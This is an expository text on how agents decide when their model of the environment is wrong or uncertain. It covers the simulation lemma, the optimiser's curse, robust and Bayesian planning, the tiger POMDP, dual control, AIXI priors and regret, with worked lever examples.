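For Markov decision processes, the corresponding result is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on exploration published in 2002. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the model has them right, and that its probabilities for the next state are within ε of the true ones in total variation. With discount γ, the lemma states that the value of any policy under the model differs from its true value by at most

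γε/(1 − γ)².

No value can exceed 1/(1 − γ). The error is at most a fraction γε/(1 − γ) of this maximum, so γ/(1 − γ) corresponds to the horizon T.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this bound is loose when γ is large. The usual proof lets the model misplace a further ε of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more probability than there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions still overlap, which is the side-by-side argument again, and obtain

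γε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε))).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, the old bound is 198, although no value can exceed 100, and the new bound is about 66. No smaller bound is possible, because a pair of processes reaches it. In one process, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the other, there is a probability ε at each step of moving permanently to a state that gives no reward. This has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − ε).

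For small errors the two bounds nearly coincide. One response is *policy-aware* training of simulators. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as a reason to improve the objective used to train a model, since a better proof won't help. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses the three brackets above to limit the loss from choosing a policy in a simulator. It also splits the simulator's error at each step into a response error, which is an error in what an action yields in a given state, and a state-displacement error, which arises because earlier mistakes have put the simulated system in the wrong state.

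Ortega says that if an agent doesn't know its environment, "little can be said" about how subjective and true expected utility compare. This is right if nothing limits the error, since SEU could then be 0 and EU 1, or the reverse. More can be said if the error has a known bound ε, but ε has to cover every history and action, including those the agent never tries. The agent in the second row of the table has a flawless record of predictions, but its ε is 0.6. Its designer can't determine ε from that record, so Ortega's description of such agents as "somewhat fragile" still applies.

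### The optimiser's curse

The bound allows SEU to be too high or too low. For the policy that the agent actually chooses, it tends to be too high. Since SEU(π̂) is at least SEU(π*), rearranging gives

[SEU(π̂) − EU(π̂)] − [SEU(π*) − EU(π*)] ≥ EU(π*) − EU(π̂).

When the agent chooses a suboptimal policy, its model must overrate that policy relative to the best one by at least the expected utility lost. The model overrates the chosen policy by 1.2 in the first row of the table and underrates the best policy by 1.2 in the second.

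Suppose now that there are two risky levers, each of which really pays with probability 0.5. The designer's estimate for each is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, independently of the other, so neither estimate is biased. The designer knows that the safe lever pays with probability 0.55. With probability 3/4, at least one risky lever has an estimate of 0.6, and the agent pulls it. Otherwise it pulls the safe lever. Per pull, it expects an average of

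0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.5875

payoffs and gets

0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.5125.

Ignoring the estimates and always pulling the safe lever would have given 0.55. With ten such risky levers, the agent almost always finds one with an inflated estimate, so it expects nearly 0.6 but gets barely 0.5.

The agent is also disappointed on average whenever the errors average out to zero for each policy separately, even though such errors aren't biased towards any policy. The average of the highest SEU is at least as high as the average SEU of π*, which is EU(π*). EU(π*) is at least as high as the true expected utility of whatever policy the agent chooses.

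James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. They simulated a choice between three options, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1 in the estimates. If the options are equally good, the true value of the one with the highest estimate is on average 0.85 below that estimate. The gap shrinks as the true values move apart, because errors then change the choice less often. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average gap of 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and 0.07 when they are three units apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for a spacing of one unit, so the gap shrinks more slowly than first reported.

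They proposed a hierarchical Bayesian analysis as a remedy, according to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). This analysis moves each estimate towards what is typical of similar options, and moves it further when the estimate is noisier. In the example with two risky levers, a designer who knew that such levers generally pay about half the time would suspect that an estimate of 0.6 was too high.

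Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, collected 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from a policy chosen with data. All but two used a model to estimate what the policy would achieve. To test how wrong such estimates can be, they simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method still produced estimated employment gains of about 60%, which is within the range of 22% to 75% published for real refugee data.

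A common safeguard is to split the data, choosing the policy with a model fitted to one half and evaluating it with a model fitted to the other. This works if the errors are pure noise, because the two models' errors are then independent. It can fail if both models have the same bias, for instance because both are linear and the true relationship is curved. Bastani and colleagues show that the spurious gain can then be arbitrarily large, even if the model predicts past data accurately. The new policy makes choices that were rare in those data, where the bias may be large.

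Bastani and colleagues prefer methods that count only cases where the past assignment matches what the new policy would have done. These methods require past assignments to have been random, and their results can be very noisy. The simulation doesn't show that real refugee matching fails. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, the team behind one of the matching systems confirmed gains using a method that doesn't rely on a model of the outcomes.

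### Linear-quadratic control

The bounds so far grow in proportion to the error, for small errors. In one important class of problems, the loss can be much smaller than that, but a slightly larger error can be disastrous. In linear-quadratic control, the state x is a list of numbers, such as the position and speed of a vehicle. The next state depends linearly on the present one and on the control u:

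xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + noise.

The cost at each step is a weighted sum of squares that penalises straying from a target and using a lot of control. If the agent sees the state, the best policy is a fixed linear rule, uₜ = K xₜ, which the designer computes from A, B and the cost. If the agent has only noisy measurements, it applies the same rule to a running estimate of the state. A Kalman filter produces this estimate by combining the model's prediction with each new measurement.

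Engineers knew that the version with a visible state tolerates considerable errors in the strength of the control. In 1978 John Doyle showed that the version with noisy measurements has no such guarantee. Doyle's example has two state variables and a control whose true strength is m times what the model assumes. Let f be the strength of the controller's reaction to the estimated state and d the strength of the filter's reaction to new measurements. The system is stable only if

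m < 1 + 1/(d × f).

Both f and d are optimal for the model, and a suitable choice of costs and noise can make them as large as you like. If both are 10,000, the system becomes unstable when the control is stronger than assumed by more than one part in a hundred million. The state then swings ever further from its target, and the cost grows without limit. If the agent could see the state, the same system would remain stable even with the control at a thousandth of its assumed strength. The Tε bound doesn't apply here, because it requires utility to lie in a fixed range.

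More than forty years later, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved a much more encouraging result in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*. Suppose the designer estimates A and B with an error of at most ε and computes the policy as if the estimates were exact. If ε is small enough, the extra cost is at most Cε², where C depends on the system. This bound holds when the state is visible and, with a similar condition on the estimated filter, when measurements are noisy.

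The square appears because the loss is flat around its minimum. Suppose the loss from a control u is (u − b)², and the designer's estimate of b is too high by ε. The agent picks u = b + ε and loses ε², so reducing ε tenfold cuts the loss a hundredfold. In linear-quadratic control, the rule K shifts by an amount roughly proportional to ε, and the loss grows with the square of that shift. With the two levers, the agent can only choose one or the other. A small error in θ usually causes no loss, but if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of 0.55, the agent switches levers, and the loss per pull can be almost as large as the error.

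Doyle's example doesn't contradict this, because both C and the meaning of "small enough" depend on the system. Every system covered by the theorem tolerates some error, and within that range the loss is quadratic in the error. Doyle showed that no single tolerance works for all systems, and Mania and colleagues give an even simpler reason. If the control has a tiny effect but the estimate of that effect is zero, the model may have no stabilising policy, however small the difference. A designer who has only estimates of A and B may also find it hard to tell whether the error is small enough.

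Mania and colleagues compare this approach with an earlier robust controller by Sarah Dean and colleagues, which explicitly allows for model error. The robust controller tolerates larger errors, but its guaranteed loss is proportional to ε instead of ε². Trusting the estimates is therefore dangerous while they are poor but better once they are good. Estimation errors typically shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so the robust controller needs four times as much data to halve its guaranteed loss, while the controller that trusts its estimates needs only twice as much.

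### Planning for the worst model

A designer who doesn't know which model is right may still be able to list the candidates or give a range for each probability. Robust planning finds each policy's lowest expected utility across these possible models, then chooses the policy for which that value is highest. If the true model is among those considered, the chosen policy's true expected utility is at least this worst-case value, so the guarantee isn't subject to the optimiser's curse.

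For a Markov decision process, let 𝒬(s, a) be the set of candidate distributions over the next state after action a in state s. If the reward may depend on the next state, the robust Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over actions a of [ min over q in 𝒬(s, a) of ( sum over next states s′ of q(s′) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)) ) ].

Rosas and colleagues credit it to two 2005 papers, one by Garud Iyengar and the other by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. Value iteration still works because the formula remains a contraction.

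The equation takes the minimum separately for each state and action, which keeps the recursion simple but can make the plan too cautious. Suppose the designer knows that one of two levers pays with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, but not which is which. Taking separate minima assigns 0.2 to both levers, which the designer knows is false.

The racing car example shows how much value a cautious policy can give up. With a discount of 0.9, driving fast when cool and slow when warm was worth 15.5 starting from cool, and always driving slow was worth 10. Now suppose the designer knows only that driving fast wrecks a cool car at once with some probability between 0 and 0.05, taken from its chance of staying cool. A wreck again gives −10 and ends the run. If every later state is worth 10, driving fast for one step scores 9.95 in the worst case, just below the 10 from driving slow.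 The robust policy therefore always drives slow. If the added probability of a wreck is actually 0, this policy loses 5.5. If it is 0.05, driving fast when cool is worth about 9.78, so the robust policy gains only 0.22.

Robust planning can also make a hidden error permanent. If θ may be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the agent plans for the worst case, 0.2, and pulls the safe lever forever, exactly as the agent that was certain of 0.2 does.

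### Doubting every model on the list

Robust planning still assumes that the true law is in the set. Formenti uses a classification by Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci that distinguishes the failure of this assumption, called misspecification, from risk and ambiguity. The designer faces risk if θ is known to be 0.8, because the next pull may still miss. The designer faces ambiguity if θ is either 0.2 or 0.8 and the designer doesn't know which. The model is misspecified if neither value is right, perhaps because the lever has no fixed θ and pays on every third pull.

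A way to guard against misspecification is to consider every possible law but penalise those far from a reference model P. In the multiplier preferences that Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced in 2001, a policy's score is the minimum, over all laws p, of

average utility under p + λ × (relative entropy of p from P).

The minimum equals −λ × log(average under P of exp(−U/λ)), which is the exponential score from the discussion of recursions, with β = −1/λ. Backward induction therefore still applies when utility is a sum of rewards. A larger λ expresses more trust in P. For a single pull of the risky lever with a reference value of θ = 0.8, the score is 0.70 at λ = 1, 0.59 at λ = 0.5 and 0.53 at λ = 0.4. A designer who fully trusts the 0.55 for the safe lever would switch to it at some λ between 0.5 and 0.4. With this method, the designer chooses λ instead of a set, but still has to judge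 how much distrust is reasonable.

Recent work studies decision makers who consider a set of models but fear that all of them are wrong. Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues gave axioms for such preferences in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020). Their decision maker calculates a penalised worst case around each model and then combines the results. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) has one parameter for the attitude to not knowing which model is right and another for the fear that none is, so a designer can be more cautious about the second than the first. *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (2025) uses robust planning over a set of distributions, which a Bayesian method constructs from data in a way that allows for the model family being wrong.

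Formenti applies Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' criterion to players who repeatedly face strangers and see only part of what the others do. Under two further assumptions, one of which is that players observe their own payoffs, more cautious players can get stuck in more self-confirming equilibria, because untried actions look worse to them. This is not true in general. Better feedback has a more reliable effect, since it never adds to the combinations of actions in which players can get stuck and may remove some. If a display showed what the risky lever would have paid each time the agent pulled the safe one, and that lever would have paid four times out of five, the agent's observations would contradict a belief that θ = 0.2.

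## Can an unknown environment be treated as a known one?

If a designer can list the laws an environment might follow and is willing to assign each a probability, the designer can average them into a single law, using those probabilities as weights, and have the agent plan as if that average were the known environment. This agent will sometimes choose an option with a lower immediate payoff because it can learn from the result, even though its only goal is to maximize expected utility.

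### Averaging the candidate laws

Let θ label the candidate laws Q_θ, and let w(θ) be the prior probability of each, meaning its probability before the agent has observed anything. The Bayesian mixture is

P(h) = sum over θ of w(θ) × Q_θ(h).

If we use this P as the model in the formula for subjective expected utility and change the order of the sums, we get

SEU(π) = sum over θ of w(θ) × EU_θ(π),

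where EU_θ(π) is the expected utility of π if Q_θ is the true law. The policy with the highest SEU is called Bayes-optimal. It is the policy that does best on average over the candidates. Ortega and Braun call the mixture a "super-environment", and backward induction works on it as on any other law.

Backward induction needs a probability for each next observation. The probability that Q_θ is the true law and that history h occurs is w(θ) × π(h) × Q_θ(h). Dividing by the sum of these products over all candidates gives the posterior probability of θ, its probability in the light of h:

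w(θ ∣ h) = w(θ) × Q_θ(h) / (sum over θ′ of w(θ′) × Q_θ′(h)).

The factor π(h) has cancelled, so the agent's own choices are no evidence about the environment. Only the observations that follow them are. The prediction for the next observation is

P(o ∣ h, a) = sum over θ of w(θ ∣ h) × Q_θ(o ∣ h, a).

After seeing o, the agent multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability of o under that candidate, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

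Suppose a factory tosses a fair coin to decide whether to install a risky lever with θ = 0.8 or one with θ = 0.2. The mixture is then the environment law, and an agent that plans with it knows its environment in Ortega's sense, although it doesn't know which lever it has. If there was no coin toss and the probabilities only express the designer's uncertainty, the calculation is the same. Ortega describes this as treating the mixture "as if" it were a real environment. But θ then has one fixed value, and a policy's subjective expected utility may differ from its true expected utility, although the two agree on average over the prior.

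The reduction treats ignorance about the law in the same way as chance within it. The people in Ellsberg's experiment who preferred known odds treated the two differently. If the designer's prior treats black and yellow balls alike, black is as probable as red, so a bet on black is as good as a bet on red. Someone who thinks it is reasonable to prefer known odds will not accept the reduction, and may prefer robust planning.

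### Why the agent tries the risky lever

Let θ be 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, and let utility be the number of payoffs in two pulls. On the first pull, the risky lever pays with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is less than the safe lever's 0.55. An agent with only one pull should choose the safe lever.

With two pulls, the first result matters for the second choice. If the risky lever pays, the posterior probability of θ = 0.8 rises to 0.8, and the lever will pay again with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it misses, this probability falls to 0.32, and the agent should switch to the safe lever. Starting with the risky lever is therefore worth

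0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.115.

If the agent starts with the safe lever, it learns nothing about θ, so its best second pull is the safe lever again, for a total of 1.10. Relative to that, starting with the risky lever loses 0.05 on the first pull and gains 0.5 × (0.68 − 0.55) = 0.065 on the second.

| Policy | If θ = 0.8 | If θ = 0.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky first, stay after a payoff, switch after a miss | 1.55 | 0.68 | 1.115 |
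| Safe twice | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Risky twice | 1.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The Bayes-optimal policy isn't the best one for either value of θ. An agent that knows θ = 0.8 shouldn't switch after a miss, but for an agent that doesn't know θ, the miss is evidence that θ is 0.2.

Exploring is only slightly better here, since the agent would pull the safe lever both times if it paid with probability above 0.56. Exploration is worth more when more pulls remain, because a good lever found early can be used for longer. With one pull left, the agent should choose the risky lever only if the probability that θ = 0.8 is above 0.583. This threshold falls to 0.483 with two pulls left and to 0.416 with three.

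Learning agents face the exploration–exploitation dilemma, in which they have to choose between the option that looks best now and one that may teach them more. Many methods add a rule or bonus to make an agent explore. Ortega and Braun observe that planning on the mixture "directly bypasses" the dilemma, because the expected utility already includes the value of what the agent may learn. However, this makes the planning problem harder.

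### Hidden states and belief states

The lever problem has the form of a known environment with a hidden state, θ. This state never changes, and the agent gets evidence about it from the payoffs. In general, the state may change as the agent acts. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) studies this general problem for an agent with a complete and correct model of its world.

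The agent can summarise its history by a belief state, which gives the probability b(s) of each hidden state s. Suppose it takes action a and observes o. The new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(o ∣ s′, a) × (sum over s of T(s′ ∣ s, a) × b(s)) / P(o ∣ b, a),

where T gives the probability of moving from one state to another, O gives the probability of the observation in the new state, and P(o ∣ b, a) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the state never changes, the sum is just b(s′), and the formula becomes the update for θ.

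Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot the opposite way. If the robot runs into the end of the corridor, it stays where it is. The robot starts on one of the three ordinary squares, each with probability 1/3. If it moves east and doesn't see the goal, the probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 become 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second such move they are 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. The robot has learned that it is probably at the east end, although it knew every probability in its model from the start.

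The belief state b, a probability distribution over the hidden states, contains everything in the history that helps the agent predict what comes next, so it can serve as the observed state in an MDP. The reward for an action in this MDP is the average of its rewards in the hidden states, weighted by b. The agent can't choose its beliefs, and when the model is correct, a state with belief 0.7 is the current state in 70% of such cases. The agent is therefore not rewarded for merely believing that it is in a good state, although Kaelbling and colleagues admit that it looks that way. If the prior only expresses a designer's opinion, the beliefs may not match how often each state occurs in such cases.

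### The tiger problem

In the best-known example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a prize. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Opening the door with the prize gives a reward of 10, and opening the door with the tiger gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct side with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

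Guessing is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average. If b is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth

10b − 100(1 − b) = 110b − 100.

With one step left, this is better than paying 1 to listen only if b is above 0.9. Hearing the tiger once on the left raises b from 0.5 to 0.85, which isn't enough, since opening the right-hand door would then be worth −6.5. Hearing it twice on the left raises b to

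0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97,

and opening the right-hand door is then worth about 6.7.

So a single hearing does not help an agent that has only one step left after it. With three steps, the agent can listen twice and open a door if both hearings agree, which happens with probability 0.745. If they disagree, it listens again, because guessing would be worse. This plan is worth −2 + 0.745 × 6.68 − 0.255 ≈ 2.7. An agent that considered only how the next hearing could improve its next decision would not find this plan.

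With a discounted, infinite horizon, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the agent should listen until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. It needs to remember only this difference. The agent then earns about 4.0 per round on average, after subtracting the penalty for listening. Waiting for a lead of three would raise this to about 5.2, but each round would take longer, and the average reward per step would fall from 1.08 to 0.98. If listening indicates the correct side only 65% of the time, the required lead grows to five.

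### What is information worth?

Free information can't lower the expected utility of an agent that plans with the mixture. Whatever the agent observes, it can still follow the plan it would have followed without the observation, and that plan has the same expected utility as before when averaged over the possible observations. The agent gains if some possible observation would make another plan better. This argument assumes that looking doesn't change the environment, which is false in the Newcomb-like cases where an agent avoided looking into the box.

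In the lever problem, an agent told the value of θ before its first pull would average 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 1.35 payoffs, so it should give up at most 1.35 − 1.115 = 0.235 payoffs for this information. A free trial of the risky lever, whose payoff doesn't count, raises the expected number of payoffs to 1.238 and is therefore worth 0.123. But information usually comes as a by-product of acting. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that their framework makes no distinction between acting and gathering information, since in general every action does some of both. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions also uses up time, and a robot that crashes into a wall also learns that it was in a dead end.

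The same idea underlies dual control, which began with Feldbaum's *Dual control theory. I* (1960). Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, identify dual control with planning on a mixture. Following Feldbaum, they treat the unknown parameters as part of the hidden state.

Their simplest example has a state x and a control u, and the next state is

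x′ = a x + b u + noise.

The cost is x′² + c u², so the controller wants to bring the state to zero without using much control. It knows a and c. Its belief about b has mean b̂ and variance σ². A certainty-equivalent controller, which acts as if b were exactly b̂, chooses

u = −a b̂ x / (c + b̂²).

A cautious controller minimises the expected cost of the next step. The uncertainty about b adds σ²u² to this cost, so the controller chooses

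u = −a b̂ x / (c + b̂² + σ²).

Neither controller takes into account what it will learn. If the noise has variance v, the variance of its belief after the next observation is

σ² v / (u² σ² + v),

so a larger control gives a better estimate. Suppose a, b̂, c, v and x are all 1 and σ² is 9. The certainty-equivalent controller chooses u = −0.5, which happens to lower the variance to 2.8. The cautious one chooses u = −0.09, which leaves it at 8.4. With σ² = 100, the cautious controller does almost nothing and reduces its uncertainty by only 1%. Klenske and Hennig call this the "turn-off phenomenon": a controller that is very uncertain hardly acts, so it doesn't learn, so it remains uncertain. In the lever problem, certainty equivalence has this effect. An agent that replaces θ by its mean, 0.5, pulls the safe lever every time and learns nothing.

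The cautious rule is optimal when only one step remains, just as the safe lever is optimal for a single pull. Probing can help only when at least two steps remain. In Klenske and Hennig's two-step example, the expected cost is lowest for first controls on either side of zero, so the best controller deliberately disturbs the system. Exact dual control is unsolvable in practice for most systems. Even in this example, Klenske and Hennig had to estimate the expected cost by random sampling, because the averages have no closed form.

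Probing isn't always worthwhile when the state is hidden. In linear-quadratic control with known A and B, the controls don't affect how fast the Kalman filter's uncertainty shrinks, provided the measurement noise doesn't depend on the controls or the state. The controller can act on its estimate and ignore the estimate's uncertainty. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) shows that if the noise depends on the state, as it would for a sensor that works better in some places, the controls do affect the remaining uncertainty, and it can be worth moving to get a better measurement.

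### What the agent comes to know

If the true law is one of the candidates, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities. Ortega gives a proof due to Hutter. Let θ* be the true label. At each step, take the squared differences between P(o ∣ h, a) and Q(o ∣ h, a), add them up over the possible observations, and average over the histories that the agent and its environment produce. The sum of these errors over all steps satisfies

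total expected squared error ≤ ln(1/w(θ*)).

The proof uses the fact that the mixture includes the true law as one of its terms, so P(h) is at least w(θ*) × Q(h) for every history. Hence

ln(Q(h)/P(h)) ≤ ln(1/w(θ*)).

Averaging the left-hand side over the true histories gives the relative entropy of Q from P, so the relative entropy has the same bound. P(h) and Q(h) are products with one factor per step, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per step. By a standard inequality, the average of each term is at least the sum of the squared differences at that step. Adding up the steps gives the result.

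The bound doesn't depend on the horizon. With two equally likely candidates, it is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, even for a million pulls. If the agent keeps pulling the risky lever, its expected error is 0.18 on the first pull and 0.115 on the second. The bound also implies that the expected number of steps with an error above 0.01 is at most 69. The candidate laws can be as complicated as we like and may depend on the whole history.

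A designer can also treat every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. An agent that has seen k payoffs in n risky pulls then assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to a payoff on the next risky pull, a formula known as the rule of succession. The bound above doesn't apply, because each single value of θ has prior probability zero, but the predictions still converge to the true θ as n grows. Starting with the risky lever is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55 ≈ 1.108, so the agent still explores.

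If the prior excludes the true value of θ, more data may not help. Suppose the agent considers only 0.8 and 0.2, but θ is 0.52. After k payoffs and m misses, it puts the odds in favour of 0.8 at 4ᵏ⁻ᵐ to 1. Over many risky pulls, the payoffs will outnumber the misses, so the agent will become almost certain that θ is 0.8 and keep choosing the worse lever.

Even when the true law is on the list, the prediction theorem's guarantee covers only the histories that occur. Ortega points out that the guarantee holds for every policy, but the posterior may never settle on the true θ. For example, an agent that always pulls the safe lever has no prediction error but never comes to know its environment in Ortega's sense. The theorem is therefore little help in judging how good the agent's choices are.

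### A mixture of all computable environments

A designer can make the list of candidate environments as long as possible to avoid leaving out the true one. Hutter's agent AIXI plans on a mixture of all environments that a computer program can describe, including random ones. Its usual prior is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for environment ν. If the true environment's shortest program is 1,000 bits long, its prior probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the total expected squared error of the mixture's predictions is at most 1,000 × ln 2 ≈ 693, however long the interaction lasts.

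The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the universal Turing machine that runs it. This matters little for prediction, because any such machine can simulate any other with a program of fixed length, so changing the machine changes the bound on prediction error only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that no similar result holds for AIXI's choices. They construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow almost any policy the designer chooses.

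Let π be any computable policy, and scale rewards so that values run from 0 to 1. Leike and Hutter add a trap to the ordinary mixture. The trap behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows π, but if the agent ever departs from π, all later rewards are 0. They give the trap a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/(1 + ε). Departing from π is then worth at most

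1/(1 + ε) × 0 + ε/(1 + ε) × 1 < ε.

Following π is worth the same in the trap as in the ordinary mixture. The agent follows π as long as this value is above ε. With ε = 0.01, any policy worth more than 0.01 keeps the agent from trying anything else.

Experience can't correct this prior. While the agent follows π, the trap and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions, so their weights never change. Murjani and Patel's agent that always waits in the corridor had the same problem. The dogmatic prior still gives every computable environment a positive probability, so the prediction bound still holds, with a larger constant. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third one right. AIXI with this prior follows π and does worse than random guessing.

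The result applies to Bayesian agents in general, provided the designer can choose the weights freely and the class of environments includes such traps. An important exception is the class of MDPs in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. If the agent also becomes increasingly far-sighted, the Bayes-optimal policy eventually does as well as the best policy.

Leike and Hutter regard the machine behind the dogmatic prior as unnatural, but they have no general definition of a natural machine. One could require that the chosen machine and some reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program, but then the designer has to choose the reference machine. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", optimal only with respect to a prior. Somebody still has to pick that prior, even when it covers everything computable, just as in the two-lever example, where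 the agent tries the risky lever if the prior probability of θ = 0.8 is 0.5 but not if it is 0.45.

### Unbounded utility

A mixture this wide also limits which utility functions the designer can use. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considers an agent that gives every computable environment a positive probability and whose utility depends on an endless sequence of perceptions. If utility has no upper limit, and a program can find perceptions that guarantee arbitrarily high utility, then the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, and a program can find perceptions that guarantee arbitrarily low utility, then the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

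The reason is that short programs can produce enormous numbers. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before it stops. For any computable function f, B(n) exceeds f(n) for infinitely many n. De Blanc assumes that a program can calculate a positive lower limit on the prior probability of each environment, as with a prior that halves from one program to the next. The probabilities then can't shrink fast enough to make up for the growth in utility. There are infinitely many environments for which

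probability × utility ≥ 1,

and a sum with infinitely many such terms has no finite value.

These environments deliver their utility whatever the agent does, so they give it no reason to pursue a huge but improbable reward. The problem is that the expected utility that should rank its policies has no finite value. De Blanc also builds the environments to agree with everything the agent has seen so far, so no amount of evidence removes the problem.

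De Blanc notes that the simplest remedy is a bounded utility function. Savage's postulates imply one, and a discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 is also bounded. The designer could also consider fewer environments. Another option is to let utility depend on something other than perceptions, but the expected utility may still not exist in that case.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture predict the beginning of a history and then stop producing output. The designer can't remove them, because no algorithm can determine in every case whether a program will keep producing output. After some histories, the mixture's probabilities for the next observation therefore add up to less than 1. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) ask what the missing probability means for an agent with a general utility function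 over histories.

One common answer is that the missing probability is the probability of the agent's death. The designer then has to assign a utility to histories that end early. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying, and they propose treating it as total ignorance about what comes next. The model then corresponds to a set of probability distributions, each of which assigns the missing probability to some continuation of the history. They evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, which here equals the policy's lowest expected utility over the set. This is robust planning applied only to the part of the future that the hypotheses leave open.

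If no reward is negative and a reward of 0 is possible, the two interpretations agree. The worst continuation is then an endless series of zeros, which, like death, adds nothing to the discounted sum. In other cases the interpretations can lead to different choices. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an environment with two actions, where the reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. Action 1 always earns 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time the predictions have a probability of 1/2 of stopping before the reward arrives.

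| Policy | Missing probability as death | Missing probability as ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

If the predictions stop because the agent has died, it receives nothing more, and action 1 is the better choice. If they stop because the hypothesis doesn't cover what happens next, the agent assumes it will get the lowest reward the environment can give, which here is 1. Action 2 then never does worse than action 1 and may do better.

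Treating the missing probability as ignorance also has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate the utility function from below, and the distant future matters less and less under that function, then a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. With negative rewards, this can fail if the missing probability stands for death. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone is no reason to expect the worst. They suggest that future work might instead look for a justified way to rescale the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

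## What does a learning agent lose by not knowing the environment?

Planning on a mixture makes the best use of a designer's beliefs, but the agent will usually still get less than it would if it knew the law. Learning theorists call the shortfall regret. For a policy π in an environment with law Q,

regret = (highest true expected utility of any policy) − EU(π).

Regret is never negative. A designer who knows the environment's law Q can reduce it to zero by backward induction, so regret measures what an agent loses by not knowing Q.

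### Regret in the two-lever example

With utility equal to the number of payoffs in two pulls, the best policy earns 1.6 if θ = 0.8 and 1.1 if θ = 0.2. Subtracting what each policy earns gives its regret:

| Policy | If θ = 0.8 | If θ = 0.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky first, stay after a payoff, switch after a miss | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.235 |
| Safe twice | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Risky twice | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

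The first policy is Bayes-optimal when the two values of θ are equally likely. Its average regret is 1.35 − 1.115 = 0.235, which is the value of being told θ in advance. In general, a policy's average regret is the average utility of an informed agent minus the policy's expected utility under the mixture. The informed agent's average utility, 1.35 here, does not depend on what the uninformed agent does, so the Bayes-optimal policy always has the lowest average regret, and that regret equals the value of the missing information.

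A designer who doesn't trust the prior may prefer to limit the worst-case regret. If the agent follows the first policy with probability 0.57 and otherwise pulls the safe lever twice, its regret is about 0.24 for either value of θ. No policy has a lower worst-case regret, because if θ = 0.8 has a prior probability of 0.483, every policy has an average regret of at least 0.24. Randomising reduces the worst-case regret here, although it can't raise expected utility when the law is known.

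### Thompson sampling

Exact planning on a mixture is often impractical. In 1933 William Thompson asked how to compare two drugs while giving as few patients as possible the worse one. He suggested that if the first drug is better with probability P, it should go to a share P of the next patients. Ortega and Braun extend this idea to any set of candidate environments:

1. For each candidate law, find the policy that would be best if the agent knew that law.
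2. Draw one candidate at random, using the current posterior probabilities.
3. Act as that candidate's policy prescribes, then update the probabilities and draw again.

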